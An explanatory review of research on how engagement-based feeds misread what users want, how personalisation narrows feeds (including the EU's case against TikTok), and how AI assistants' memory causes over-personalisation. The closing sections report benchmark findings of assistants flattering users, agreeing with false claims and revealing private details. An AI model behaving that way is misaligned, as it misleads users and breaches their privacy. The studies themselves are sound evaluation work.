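*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping somebody will move it out of reach. The paper models a media platform whose managers, like this host, only want to please, so any harm in the model comes from misreading behaviour and not from pursuing advertising money.

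The model gives each user an impulsive self and a reflective self. Each video hooks the impulsive self with probability p, in which case the user watches the next one without considering whether to leave. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, taking into account that the impulsive self may prolong the visit.

The reflective self wants only so many videos. After each one, there is a probability q that she still wants another, so on average she wants 1/(1 − q). Each video she wants has a value v, but watching it means giving up something else worth W. Once she has had enough, further videos are worth nothing to her and still cost W each. The impulsive self keeps her watching for another p/(1 − p) videos on average. This gives two formulas:

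videos watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − Wp/(1 − p)

The platform can observe how many videos the user watches but not the net value. Suppose that q is 0.9, so the user wants ten videos, and that v is 1.5 and W is 1. The platform then makes its videos harder to stop watching but no better.

| Chance that a video hooks her | Videos she wants | Extra videos | Total watched | Net value to her |
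|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 50% | 10 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| 75% | 10 | 3 | 13 | 2 |
| 80% | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| 90% | 10 | 9 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

From the first row to the fourth, viewing rises by 40% and the value of the visit falls by 80%. At a 90% chance, a visit would last 19 videos and leave her worse off by 4, so she stops opening the app. The platform's engagement figures climb steadily and then collapse. Engineers who maximised viewing would choose the setting just before she quits, where she watches 15 videos and the app is worth nothing to her.

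Suppose instead that the platform finds videos that hold her interest for longer, so that she wants 14 of them and none hooks her. She again watches 14 videos, but the net value is 7 instead of 1. Her visits are equally long in both cases, so the platform can't use their length to tell the cases apart.

### When engagement is a good guide

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising engagement comes close to maximising value if no content is very "moreish" (likely to keep people consuming on impulse) and all items are about equally valuable. They compare such content to salad, because a host can keep refilling the salad bowl without harming the guests. A library of recipes or repair guides might meet both conditions.

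The equal-value condition is necessary because engagement can be misleading even when nobody acts on impulse. Suppose a platform replaces ten concise tutorials, each worth 1.5 to a user, with a drawn-out series of 16, each worth 1.25. If she needs the whole series, she watches more, but her net value falls from 5 to 4.

Hooks aren't always bad either, since gripping videos are often more enjoyable. In the original example, suppose that the value of each video rises from 1.5 to 1.7 when half of them hook her, and to 1.8 when three-quarters do. Her net value rises from 5 to 6 and then falls back to 5, while her viewing rises throughout. A platform in this position should make its videos somewhat more gripping, but it can't tell from viewing figures when to stop.

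The model assumes that the reflective self's judgement is the person's real preference. But someone who plans to watch documentaries all evening and enjoys cat videos instead may have planned badly. The model also assumes that people can predict how much a visit will be worth to them. If they are too optimistic, they will keep opening an app that leaves them worse off, and engagement will never collapse.

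### Comparing feeds with people's own judgements

To find out whether real feeds show this gap, researchers have to ask people about the posts a system selected for them. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) surveyed 806 Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw both sets mixed in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

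The table gives the difference in ratings between the engagement-based tweets and the chronological ones in standard deviations, which measure how much the ratings normally vary.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Reader wants tweets like this (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this (political tweets) | −0.18 |
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
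| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |

Overall, people preferred the tweets chosen by the ranking, but only by a tiny margin, and for political tweets they preferred the chronological selection. Twitter's experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with engagement-based ranking. The two-selves model predicts this combination of more time and hardly any more satisfaction when a feed becomes harder to leave. People may also have stayed longer for other reasons, such as a wider choice of accounts.

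The audit covered one moment for each person, and its participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. Twitter also influenced the chronological tweets, because its recommendations affect whom people follow.

Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, tested whether hurried choices in particular mislead software. In their first experiment, 981 people each chose four films from a list of recommendations. The researchers had randomly given each recommendation a name that suggested the recommender's race and gender. Half the conditions were rushed, with five minutes on a clock that counted down in milliseconds, and half allowed 15 minutes. People favoured films recommended by members of their own group by 3.1 percentage points when rushed and 1.4 points when not.

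A second experiment, with 753 white men, did not repeat this result. The men's preference for their own group was 0.5 points when they were rushed and 0.8 when they were not, and either figure could be due to chance. Yet recommenders that the researchers trained on these choices favoured the men's own group, by 3.3 places in the ranking after rushed choices and 1.9 after unhurried ones. Agan and colleagues explain that software averages over many choices, which brings out a bias too faint to detect in the raw data. The same averaging could also turn a chance pattern into a consistent bias, so the experiment is weak evidence about what people prefer in a hurry, though better evidence that ranking can magnify small differences.

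The team then examined the Facebook feeds of 662 Americans, who rated friends' posts from 1 ("can skip") to 7 ("definitely want to see"). Among posts that people wanted equally, those by friends of their own race appeared 1.19 places higher. A similar audit of 200 people in India found a gap of 1.11 places between posts by friends of the user's own religion and posts by other friends. Facebook's friend suggestions, which people say they consider more carefully than posts, showed no detectable bias in either country.

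For some of the Americans, the researchers also recorded recent likes and comments.

| Set of ten posts | Share by people of the user's own race |
|---|---|
| Posts the user most wanted to see | 44.7% |
| First posts in the feed | 50.5% |
| Posts the user had most recently liked or commented on | 59.9% |

Software that learned only from these likes and comments would overestimate users' preference for their own group by about 15 percentage points. This gap fits the theory about automatic behaviour, but it could have other causes. People can respond only to posts that Facebook shows them, and the researchers could not see how its software worked. People may also like a cousin's holiday photo out of politeness, and posts and friend suggestions differ in many ways besides how carefully people consider them.

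Reflection does not always make people more open to others. Milli and colleagues simulated a timeline for each person from the ten tweets they said they most wanted, out of roughly 20 in the survey. These timelines contained less anger and hostility than Twitter's selection, but almost all the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own political side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of less hostile ones, hostility fell and exposure to the reader's own side did not increase. The simulation had very few tweets to choose from, so a real platform might get different results.

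In a smaller study, *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) gave Americans aged 18 to 24 one minute with a mock feed of eight posts and told them to respond instinctively. Participants then divided ten coins among eight similar posts according to what they would like in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to reliable sources, but had not engaged with those sources significantly more in the mock feed.

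This study can't show how common the gap is. Its final sample had only 20 people, and the researchers excluded four others because they showed no gap. Their threshold was also low: they counted a gap if someone engaged with low-quality news after giving that category one coin or none. Ten coins across eight posts is an average of 1.25 per post, so someone who gave one coin may have been fairly content to see such posts.

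The interviews are more informative. One participant liked a conspiracy post and then received many more that they did not want. In another task, participants arranged a news feed for an invented person, and most put accuracy and balance ahead of entertainment. Their choices partly reflect what they think other people should see. Two participants deliberately imitated a company trying to keep users on its site, and another two ended up with attention-grabbing feeds because they did not know which sources were reliable.

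### Asking people instead

If behaviour is an unreliable guide, people could instead describe the feed they want. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 400 people to do this in their own words. Half of them then answered questions from a language model about what the feed was for, which topics belonged in it and what the posts should be like. The other half wrote a second description using a form that listed the same considerations. Software used each description to select from up to 20,000 posts on the social network Bluesky, and participants compared their two feeds side by side.

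| Method for the second description | Preferred the second feed | No preference | Preferred the first feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| Structured form | 33% | 37% | 28% |

The interview helped, while the form made no significant difference. This suggests that people needed specific questions, not just a second try or a reminder of what to consider. One participant had asked for news about "my community", which the interviewer learned meant northeast Ohio. Another had asked for sports updates and got mostly football (soccer) until the interview established an interest in American leagues.

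The study compared two written descriptions, so it does not show that people would prefer such a feed to one that learns from their behaviour. The gain was also moderate. Participants liked 56% of the posts in the interview feeds and 50% in their original feeds. Some who preferred the original found the interview version repetitive. Others had given so many requirements that few posts could meet them all, so the software added irrelevant ones. One person who wanted *Star Wars* posts got more of them from the original description.

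The interview also made people more demanding. People who were interviewed gave lower ratings than the other group did, even to the posts from their first, unaided description. They may have worked out what they wanted only while answering the questions, in which case the interview helped create the preferences it recorded.

Preferences can also be unformed simply because people don't know enough to have them. A person buying a first camera can't say how large a sensor they want before learning what a sensor does. An assistant has to explain the options or show examples before its questions become useful. The buyer may then form a clear preference, which the assistant's choice of examples may have influenced.

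Stated preferences also vary over time. One young adult in the study by Kim and colleagues said people might feel liberal on some days and "something else" on others, and another thought many have no strong preference at all. What somebody watched last week may be a better guide to what they want now than a description they gave months ago.

### Using both kinds of evidence

Many platforms already run satisfaction surveys. According to Kleinberg and colleagues, these produce orders of magnitude less data than observation, so engineers can't just replace clicks with answers. But they can use the answers to check whether engagement on their platform is a good guide to what people want. If people report more satisfaction after longer visits, it probably is. If satisfaction rises with the length of a visit and then falls, the content is probably valuable but hard to stop watching.

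A platform can also ask people how long they meant to stay. If users wanted to watch 10 videos on average but watched 13, the three extra videos imply, under the two-selves model, that about 75% of videos hook them. Zero unwanted viewing would be a poor target, though, because people who never open the app also meet it.

Agan and colleagues propose using small surveys to correct the ranking. Suppose viewers click on 40% of gossip videos and 25% of science videos, but say in a survey that they wanted 20% of the gossip and 30% of the science. Clicks then overstate the desire for gossip by 20 percentage points and understate the desire for science by 5. The software can apply these corrections to videos that no survey covered, which ranks science above gossip. But a correction based on averages would also show less gossip to people who want it, unless the survey is large enough to identify them.

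Their other proposal is to use surveys to find out how much thought people give to each kind of behaviour, instead of asking what they want to see. The software then gives more weight to behaviour that takes thought, such as writing a comment, than to automatic behaviour, such as letting a video play. But people can respond deliberately to things they don't endorse. For example, X's software promoted posts that drew replies, and many of those replies were angry.

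Quality signals are estimates of how accurate, constructive or otherwise worthwhile a post is, whether or not people click on it. In *Beyond Likes*, Wu and Zhao (2025) had a language model score comments from 0 to 10 on principles from positive psychology, then asked people to choose between comments. Participants chose the comment with the higher quality score 50.9% of the time when they saw only popularity scores, and 68.5% of the time when they saw both scores. People clearly respond to such a score, but some may just have deferred to a number labelled "expert". The experiment tested showing people the scores, not using them to rank a feed.

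Another possible signal is whether an item makes sense given the rest of a person's history, which could reduce the influence of stray clicks. In *More Than What Was Chosen*, Park, Yun and colleagues deployed a recommender that combines this signal with past choices and achieved a 1.65-fold relative improvement in click-through rate. This is an impressive gain, but click-through rate doesn't show whether people were happier with what they clicked on.

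A field experiment on Bluesky suggests that a platform can rely less on engagement without making the experience worse. According to Northwestern (2026), engagement-based feeds increased users' exposure to moral outrage and political content over eight weeks around the 2024 US presidential election. Chronological feeds and more diverse feeds contained less contentious material, and users still had a positive experience.

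Long-term retention, meaning whether people keep coming back over weeks or months, may be a better behavioural measure of considered preferences. In the two-selves model, only the reflective self can begin a visit, although the impulsive self can prolong it. Milli and colleagues cite a recommender by Agarwal and others that applies this reasoning by using return visits to measure whether earlier recommendations were worthwhile.

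However, retention is a late signal. The user in the first example kept opening the app as the value of a visit fell from 5 to 1, and stopped only when another visit would have had negative value, so a platform tracking her return visits would have had no warning until she left. Return visits are even less informative when a notification prompts them, as on Douyin, because tapping an alert may be as impulsive as watching one more video.

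## Do personalised feeds narrow what people see?

The complaint that feeds narrow what people see can refer to several outcomes. Someone may go from seeing ten topics to seeing two, or from mild videos on a subject to extreme ones. They may also see the same upsetting subject so often that the repetition does harm, even if no single video would. One of these can happen without the others. For example, someone whose feed contains only cake decorating sees very few topics, but nothing extreme, and probably comes to no harm.

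### How a feed can narrow by chance

The Pólya urn model shows how a feedback loop can produce a lopsided feed for someone with balanced tastes. In this example, a person likes cooking and travel equally and watches every video they are shown. The urn starts with one ball for each topic. For each video, the system draws a ball at random, shows the person a video on that topic, and puts the ball back with another of the same kind. The balls represent the system's profile of the person's interests, and each added ball represents what the system learns when the person watches a video.

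Every split between cooking and travel videos is equally likely. With two videos, for example, the chance that the first is about cooking is 1/2. If it is, the urn then holds two cooking balls and one travel ball, so the chance that the second is also about cooking is 2/3. The chance of two cooking videos is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The chance of two travel videos is the same, which leaves 1/3 for one of each.

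The pattern continues. Any particular order of k cooking videos and n − k travel videos has this probability:

k!(n − k)! / (n + 1)!

There are n!/(k!(n − k)!) such orders, and multiplying the two expressions gives 1/(n + 1) for every k. After 100 videos, there is a 42% chance that one topic has taken up at least 80 of them. If the system had tossed a coin for each video, the chance would have been about one in a billion.

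Early luck largely determines the result. The first video moves cooking's share of the urn from 1/2 to either 2/3 or 1/3, while the hundredth moves it by less than one percentage point. If eight of the first ten videos happen to be about cooking, cooking has a 97% chance of holding the majority in the long run. The person's viewing log will then consist mostly of cooking videos, and the system's predictions will look accurate.

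*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019) gives a more general treatment. It separates two effects that people often confuse, using "filter bubble" for the system selecting limited content and "echo chamber" for the person's interests changing in response. It works out conditions under which interests become extreme, and simulates several bandit algorithms on synthetic data. The urn model includes only the first effect, because the person's tastes never change. Neither model can show how often real feeds behave this way, since the result depends on the rules the modeller chose.

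### Which assumptions matter

The urn goes wrong mainly because it counts how often the person watched a topic but not how often the system offered it. If the software divided watches by showings, and kept showing both topics, cooking and travel would score the same and the effect of early luck would fade.

The urn also picks each topic in proportion to its number of balls. A system that always showed the topic with more balls would be worse, because the first video would determine all the rest. Forgetting all but the latest 12 balls would not help either, because one topic would eventually disappear by chance and never return.

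A real but slight preference can end up filling almost the whole feed. Suppose a person watches 60% of the cooking videos and 50% of the travel videos they are shown, and the system adds a ball to the urn only when they watch. Cooking's share of the urn then slowly approaches 100%.

Exploration and limits on repetition both counteract the loop, but at very different speeds. The table gives cooking's average share of the urn for a person who likes both topics equally but whose first ten videos included eight about cooking. 12,000 videos would take a month at the 400 a day that Luo and colleagues reported.

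| Rule | After 10 videos | After about 1,200 | After about 12,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| One video in ten has a random topic | 75% | 66% | 63% |
| Never more than two in a row on one topic | 75% | 51% | 50% |

Exploration works slowly here because the system also learns from the nine in ten videos that aren't chosen at random, and those mostly reflect its own earlier choices. If it added balls only after the random videos, cooking's share would fall to about 52% after 1,200 videos.

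The limit on repetition works fast, but it pulls everybody towards an even split, including people who want more cooking videos. It also depends on the software recognising that two videos are about the same thing. If one sad video is labelled "heartbreak" and the next "loneliness", the limit may not apply.

### Evidence on the range of topics

In the best-known experiment on this question, Spotify gave one group of users podcast recommendations based on their music listening, and another group podcasts that were popular with people of similar demographics (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020, *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*). Personalisation increased podcast streams by 28.90%. It reduced the diversity of what the average person streamed by 11.51%, but increased diversity across all users taken together by 5.96%.

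The last two results are compatible. Suppose two listeners both get a popular list with one news show and one comedy. After personalisation, one hears two news shows and the other hears two programmes about football. Each hears a narrower range than before, but their programmes no longer overlap. The first figure is relevant to concerns about individuals getting stuck, and the second to concerns about everybody hearing the same few hits.

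Spotify assigned users at random, so this is good evidence that personalisation can narrow what a person consumes. But the size of the effect depends on the comparison, and a popular list is only one alternative to personalisation. The recommendations were also designed only to increase listening. A system that explored more might narrow people's choices less or even broaden them, as the Chinese platform did when it found that some users liked celebrity videos.

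Outside researchers studying TikTok have to work from what the feed shows. Some run automated test accounts that watch or like certain kinds of video, while others ask real users to donate their records. Test accounts let a researcher change one behaviour at a time, but an account that finishes every dieting video and skips everything else is more consistent than almost any person. It is therefore better evidence of how far a feed can narrow than of how far it usually does. *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations* (2023) argues for donated data because automated accounts lack the authenticity and diversity of real ones.

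*TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (2024) used donated data to separate the videos that TikTok had matched to a user's known interests from exploratory ones. Liking videos and following accounts were the main drivers of personalisation. A user who gets plenty of exploratory videos has a way out of the narrowing loop, which the basic urn lacks. This does not show whether the exploratory videos are varied enough, or whether users watch them.

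Such findings may also go out of date quickly. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that audits of the app were hard to reproduce and that their results held only for a short time. TikTok's own explanations of its recommendations are not a good substitute, because research cited in the paper found that many were generic, such as "video is popular in your country", or referred to things the user had never done.

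### Evidence on extreme content

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments, with nearly 9,000 people, on whether slanted recommendations change political views. The researchers built a website that looked like YouTube and offered real YouTube videos. They altered YouTube's actual recommendations to give some participants an ideologically balanced choice and others a slanted one. Even heavy-handed changes had only limited effects on participants' views about policy.

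This is strong evidence against the theory that a few evenings of one-sided recommendations turn moderates into extremists. However, the exposure was short, so the experiments could have missed a feedback loop that works over months. They also measured opinions on political issues, so they are weak evidence about whether a series of dieting videos affects how teenagers feel about their bodies.

Longer experiments on people's own feeds have found some effects. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 volunteers for ten days during the 2024 US presidential campaign. Moving posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility to the other party up or down the feed changed how people felt about that party by about two points on a 100-point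 scale, which is a small change, but over a short period.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a seven-week experiment with nearly 5,000 American users of X. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved towards more conservative positions on some current issues, but did not become significantly more hostile to the other side. Switching in the opposite direction had no comparable effect. One likely reason is that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after they switched it off. This resembles the urn, in that early recommendations have lasting effects that shape later ones.

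These results are about what ranking for engagement promotes, which does not always depend on personalisation. X's former head of product blamed ragebait on the prediction of replies, which had the same weight for most users. Feeds could therefore show everybody angrier posts without fitting any one person more closely. The Bluesky experiment described earlier is consistent with this, since its engagement-based feeds also increased exposure to outrage.

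### The European Commission's finding against TikTok

On 6 November 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, announced a preliminary finding mainly about repetition in TikTok's recommendations. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a loop in which the more a user interacts with a type of content, the more of it TikTok recommends. The Commission considers this harmful when the content concerns subjects such as sadness, isolation or body image, especially for minors and vulnerable adults.

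The system allegedly misinterprets why people watch what they watch. Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026) quotes the Commission's press release as saying that when somebody repeatedly watches or likes videos about weight loss, the system "interprets these interactions as positive signs of interest". This inference correctly predicts what the person will watch next, but they may be watching because they are anxious about their weight, and may feel worse with each video.

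The finding rests on two articles of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. Article 34 requires very large platforms to assess how their recommender systems contribute to risks, and Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). The Commission alleges that TikTok did neither adequately. It had already issued a preliminary finding about the app's addictive design in February.

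Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that investigators deliberately left out videos that were illegal or broke TikTok's rules. They looked instead at trends such as "what I eat in a day", which can seem harmless in a single video. Officials said they had obtained internal documents and studied some 20,000 videos with help from psychiatrists, psychologists and system designers. They said they did not need the exact algorithm, and they are keeping their testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them.

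That secrecy is understandable, but for now it prevents outsiders from checking how often ordinary users end up in such a sequence. Also, not all repetition is necessarily harmful. A grieving person may find comfort in hearing from many others who are grieving, and a strict limit on repetition would take that away. Viewing time can't distinguish this person from one who wants the videos to stop.

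### Why the existing controls may fail

To reduce repetition, TikTok spreads out similar videos ("dispersion"), lets users refresh their feeds, and provides a "Not Interested" button. Martin reports that the Commission considers dispersion ineffective, and found that refreshing helps only briefly and that tapping "Not Interested" stops working after a while. According to the press release, one reason is that the system prioritises viewing time over a user's choice to see less of something.

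A variation on the urn shows how this could happen. Suppose each tap on "Not Interested" removes one ball for sad videos, and each sad video the person watches adds one. If they tap the button on one sad video in four and watch the other three, the urn gains two balls for every four videos. The system's estimated probability that they like sad videos rises despite their repeated objections. Each tap would have to remove more than three balls for the number of balls to fall.

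The European Commission wants TikTok to rely more on explicit preferences and to stop using viewing time as a signal for recommendations (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). It also wants controls that are easier to find and use, and regular tests of the algorithm.

If TikTok stopped using viewing time to choose videos, it would help people who watch distressing videos without liking them. It might change less for people who do like them, because likes also lead TikTok to show similar videos, and the 2024 audit found that likes and follows were the main drivers of personalisation. The change would also disadvantage people who rarely tap anything, because TikTok would have far less evidence of what they enjoy.

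TikTok rejects the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate" and says they distort how its platform works. The company says it gives users "direct and intuitive control over their content experience". It can now examine the Commission's file and reply in writing. If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of the company's worldwide annual turnover.

The case may also affect other companies. Officials told reporters that they were looking beyond TikTok and that the investigation had directly inspired part of the KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September 2026. That part would ban platforms from recommending content to children based solely on engagement signals.

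### TikTok's own evidence on repetition

TikTok had described much of this risk itself in its 2025 risk report under the DSA, which uses the term "Concentrated Content". Isola notes that TikTok's report acknowledges that recommendations based on past engagement may narrow what people see, and that repeated viewing may harm well-being even when the videos comply with the rules. So the dispute is mostly about how large the risk is and whether TikTok's measures reduce it.

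The report rates the risk of repetition only as part of a broad category that also includes extended use, social comparison and dangerous challenges. TikTok rated the category's severity medium-high, its probability likely, and the risk remaining after its safeguards medium. These ratings don't show how much of the remaining risk comes from repetition, or how it differs between minors and adults.

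According to *Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026), TikTok's dispersion technique covers topics such as borderline extreme dieting and fitness, and mental health narratives. The report does not explain how much repetition TikTok allows before the technique takes effect, stating only that the company "adjusts risk tolerance based on the latest information".

The figures that TikTok offers measure other things:

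| Figure in TikTok's report | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 20,766 videos removed under the suicide and self-harm policy after user reports | Enforcement of the rules |
| 57,325 videos removed under the dangerous activity and challenges policy after user reports | Enforcement of the rules |
| 2,619,937 EU users who had filtered keywords or hashtags by March 2025 | Use of a control |

Isola's main criticism is that dispersion applies to videos that do not break the rules, so the number of removals does not show whether a user still gets a fifth video in a row on the same theme. Similarly, the number of people who filter keywords does not show what happened to their feeds afterwards. Chapman and Steinberg think such figures cannot show whether the measures are working.

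A more useful figure would be the share of users who receive, say, 20 or more videos on one sensitive theme out of 100, with dispersion on and off. TikTok has run an experiment that could have produced a similar figure. In 2021 it changed its algorithm to reduce repeated exposure to harmful subjects, but kept 10% of its US users, about 15 million people, on the old version for up to a year. According to a confidential TikTok document, reported by Bloomberg and summarised in *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows* (Stanciuc, 2026), the company wanted to know whether the safer feed reduced engagement.

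One of the users on the old version was a 16-year-old boy who died by suicide in February 2022. TikTok later reviewed the 7,563 videos he had seen in his last two weeks. It found that 73% had themes such as sadness or personal struggles but didn't break its rules, and almost 10% did break them. He saw about 390 of the permitted videos on these themes a day, which shows how concentrated one person's feed could become. Removing the prohibited videos would have done little to change that. A single case can't establish that the feed caused his death, or that the newer version would have prevented it.

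TikTok confirmed in a court filing that its tests may leave some users with the original version, but denied that this makes the platform less safe for them (Carville and Mekelburg, 2026, *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens*). Companies need control groups to learn whether a safeguard works. The objection to leaving some users without it is stronger when the test is mainly meant to measure how much the safeguard reduces engagement, and when the users, some of them children, don't know they are in the test.

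New York's lawsuit against TikTok also covers "Algo Refresh", a tool for resetting recommendations. The state alleges that TikTok gave thousands of people who tried to use such safety features versions that did nothing (Novak Jones, 2026, *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges*). If this is true, some users who tried to reset their recommendations kept receiving ones based on their old history.

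## When do AI assistants use what they remember too much?

An assistant's memory works by adding text to the language model's input. In the usual process, described in *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), software extracts facts and preferences from past conversations and stores them. When the user makes a new request, the software retrieves the memories that seem related and places them in the input alongside the request. The model then answers using both.

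### How each step can go wrong

Suppose a woman asks for a vegetarian recipe because a friend is coming to dinner. If the software stores "user is vegetarian", it has recorded a one-time request as a lasting trait, and its later restaurant suggestions may all be vegetarian.

The software usually finds memories similar to the request by comparing vectors, much as a feed finds posts for a user. Some memory is always the closest match, even when none is relevant. Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) found in *OP-Bench* that memory systems returned many entries even for questions unrelated to the user's past conversations, such as when someone who mostly talks about cooking asks how HTTP differs from HTTPS.

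A relevant memory can also get too much weight. If the woman asks where to take ten colleagues for lunch, her love of spicy food matters a little, but it shouldn't decide where the whole group eats. Hu, Long and colleagues found that, after adjusting for length, models gave memories more than twice as much attention as the user's question. Attention is only a rough guide to what influenced an answer, but the answers changed too.

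### Personal details where they don't belong

OP-Bench uses 1,700 questions for 20 users to test whether an assistant brings up personal details a question does not call for, gives nearly identical answers to different questions, or agrees with the user when it shouldn't. A higher score means less over-personalisation. GPT-4o-mini, an older model, scored 83.1 without memory and 56.0 with a simple search over past conversations. With each of three dedicated memory systems, it scored between 40.5 and 46.3. Across six models, adding memory lowered scores by 26% to 61%.

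These figures do not show how often assistants over-personalise in everyday use, because the benchmark includes only questions where memory seemed to make the answer inappropriate. Annotators compared answers with and without memory, and kept 1,700 of 4,289 candidate questions. The benchmark is better for comparing memory systems. MemOS, for example, over-personalised more than simple search, although it recalled facts far better in a separate test.

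*PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) used newer models and much longer histories. It drew on 200 composite users from the Meta dataset behind GISTBench, with over a million recorded reactions to posts. GPT-5.5 expanded these records into broader digital histories that include social media, chatbot conversations and a calendar. The benchmark separately tests for fatigue from repetition, private facts raised in the wrong setting, and unnecessary personalisation. In the chatbot fatigue test, the assistant gets a series of varied questions that could each be answered using the same preference, and it has to stop mentioning that preference after a few uses.

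The table compares models that read a user's full history with models that read only a short set of notes they had written about that user. Higher scores are better.

| The assistant should | GPT-5.5, full history | GPT-5.5, notes | Gemini 3.5 Flash, full history | Gemini 3.5 Flash, notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out unneeded personal details | 85.2 | 77.9 | 75.1 | 78.0 |
| Not raise a sensitive life event | 64.2 | 63.1 | 38.0 | 60.2 |
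| Stop repeating a preference | 96.3 | 90.3 | 91.7 | 98.2 |

Using notes instead of the full history made GPT-5.5 somewhat worse and Gemini better. In the sensitive-event test, Gemini leaked private information in 36.6% of its answers with the full history and 6.5% with notes. One reason may be that notes keep the original posts out of its input. When Jiang and colleagues added 40 sensitive posts back alongside the notes, Gemini's average score for restraint fell by 5.5 points and GPT-5.5's by 2.5, while adding 40 ordinary posts made almost no difference.

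### Preferences that may have changed

Suppose a user says she prefers savoury food, later mentions that she has been exploring local bakeries, and eventually says she has come to enjoy sweet things. Her preference is first established, then uncertain, then revised. In *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, Dey, Das and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between replies to 500 conversations covering these three states. They then tested eight models on a larger set of conversations. The models picked a reply from four options, two of which were suitable, and also wrote their own replies.

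| State of the preference | People chose a reply that acted on it | Models' own replies mainly acted on it | Models picked a suitable reply | Models wrote a suitable reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established | 90.4% | 83% | 90.3% | 83.1% |
| Uncertain | 8.5% | 59% | 82.4% | 36.9% |
| Revised | 6.2% | 52% | 83.5% | 47.9% |

When the preference was uncertain, people were about equally likely to choose a reply that asked an open question, checked the old preference or offered several options. The models could usually recognise such replies but often failed to write them. When told to use a suitable approach, they did so 95% of the time, so their main difficulty was choosing one themselves.

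PersonaMem-v3 also tests whether models stop using a short-term interest once it has ended. GPT-5.5 relied on the outdated interest in 25.7% of its answers when it used its own notes, and in 51.4% when it used Mem0, a commercial memory system that retrieves short, dated facts. After a cruise is over, a stored fact about planning it still matches a question about travel.

The table gives an example of each kind of failure. The replies in the OP-Bench rows are illustrations.

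| Failure | Situation | Poor reply | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needless personal touch | A basketball player asks how a friend who pulled a muscle while jogging can recover | Gives advice about getting back on the basketball court | OP-Bench |
| Repetition | A user interested in social justice chats about a block party, then about teamwork | Turns both conversations to social justice | OP-Bench |
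| Undue agreement | An engineer at an electric-car company asks whether everyone should switch at once, since electric cars never cause emissions | Agrees, and praises the engineer's work | OP-Bench |
| Private fact in the wrong setting | A user who once looked into facial surgery asks for a hotel | Mentions the surgery | PersonaMem-v3 |
| Stale preference | A user who has moved from three-star to four-star hotels asks for a checklist for a reunion | Plans around three-star prices | Dey and colleagues |
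| Unflagged assumption | An Android user asks how to set up an automation on their phone | States that the user is leaving Spotify for YouTube Music | Dey and colleagues |
| Too many questions | A user asks for little-known Polish indie music | Asks which kind of indie music and which bands they already like | Dey and colleagues |

### How far simulated users limit the findings

In all three studies, language models wrote the test questions and scored most of the answers. The sensitive life events in PersonaMem-v3 are invented. In the work on uncertain preferences, a model played the user and judged whether that user would accept each reply. Human annotators checked a sample of 500 items, and their agreement with the models' labels of acceptable replies was fairly high, at 0.78 out of 1.

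However, the annotators were judging replies to somebody else. One user about to have surgery might be grateful for a hotel suggestion that took it into account, while another might be horrified that the assistant knew. The studies are therefore good evidence that models use memories a request doesn't call for, and that some systems do so more than others. They are weak evidence about how often this happens to real users or how much it bothers them. They also don't cover assistants that use personal context to persuade, or companies that use chats for advertising.

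### Does memory make assistants agree with mistakes?

Sycophancy is agreement with a user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. Memory can extend it beyond a single conversation, because a view the user expressed months ago can affect an answer today. *PersistBench* (2026) lists three kinds of memory that a model may echo: strong beliefs, preferences tied to the user's identity, and claims of expertise.

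Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, used real conversations from 38 American students who asked a chatbot their ordinary questions for two weeks. They then gave five models ten personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the person had done anything wrong.

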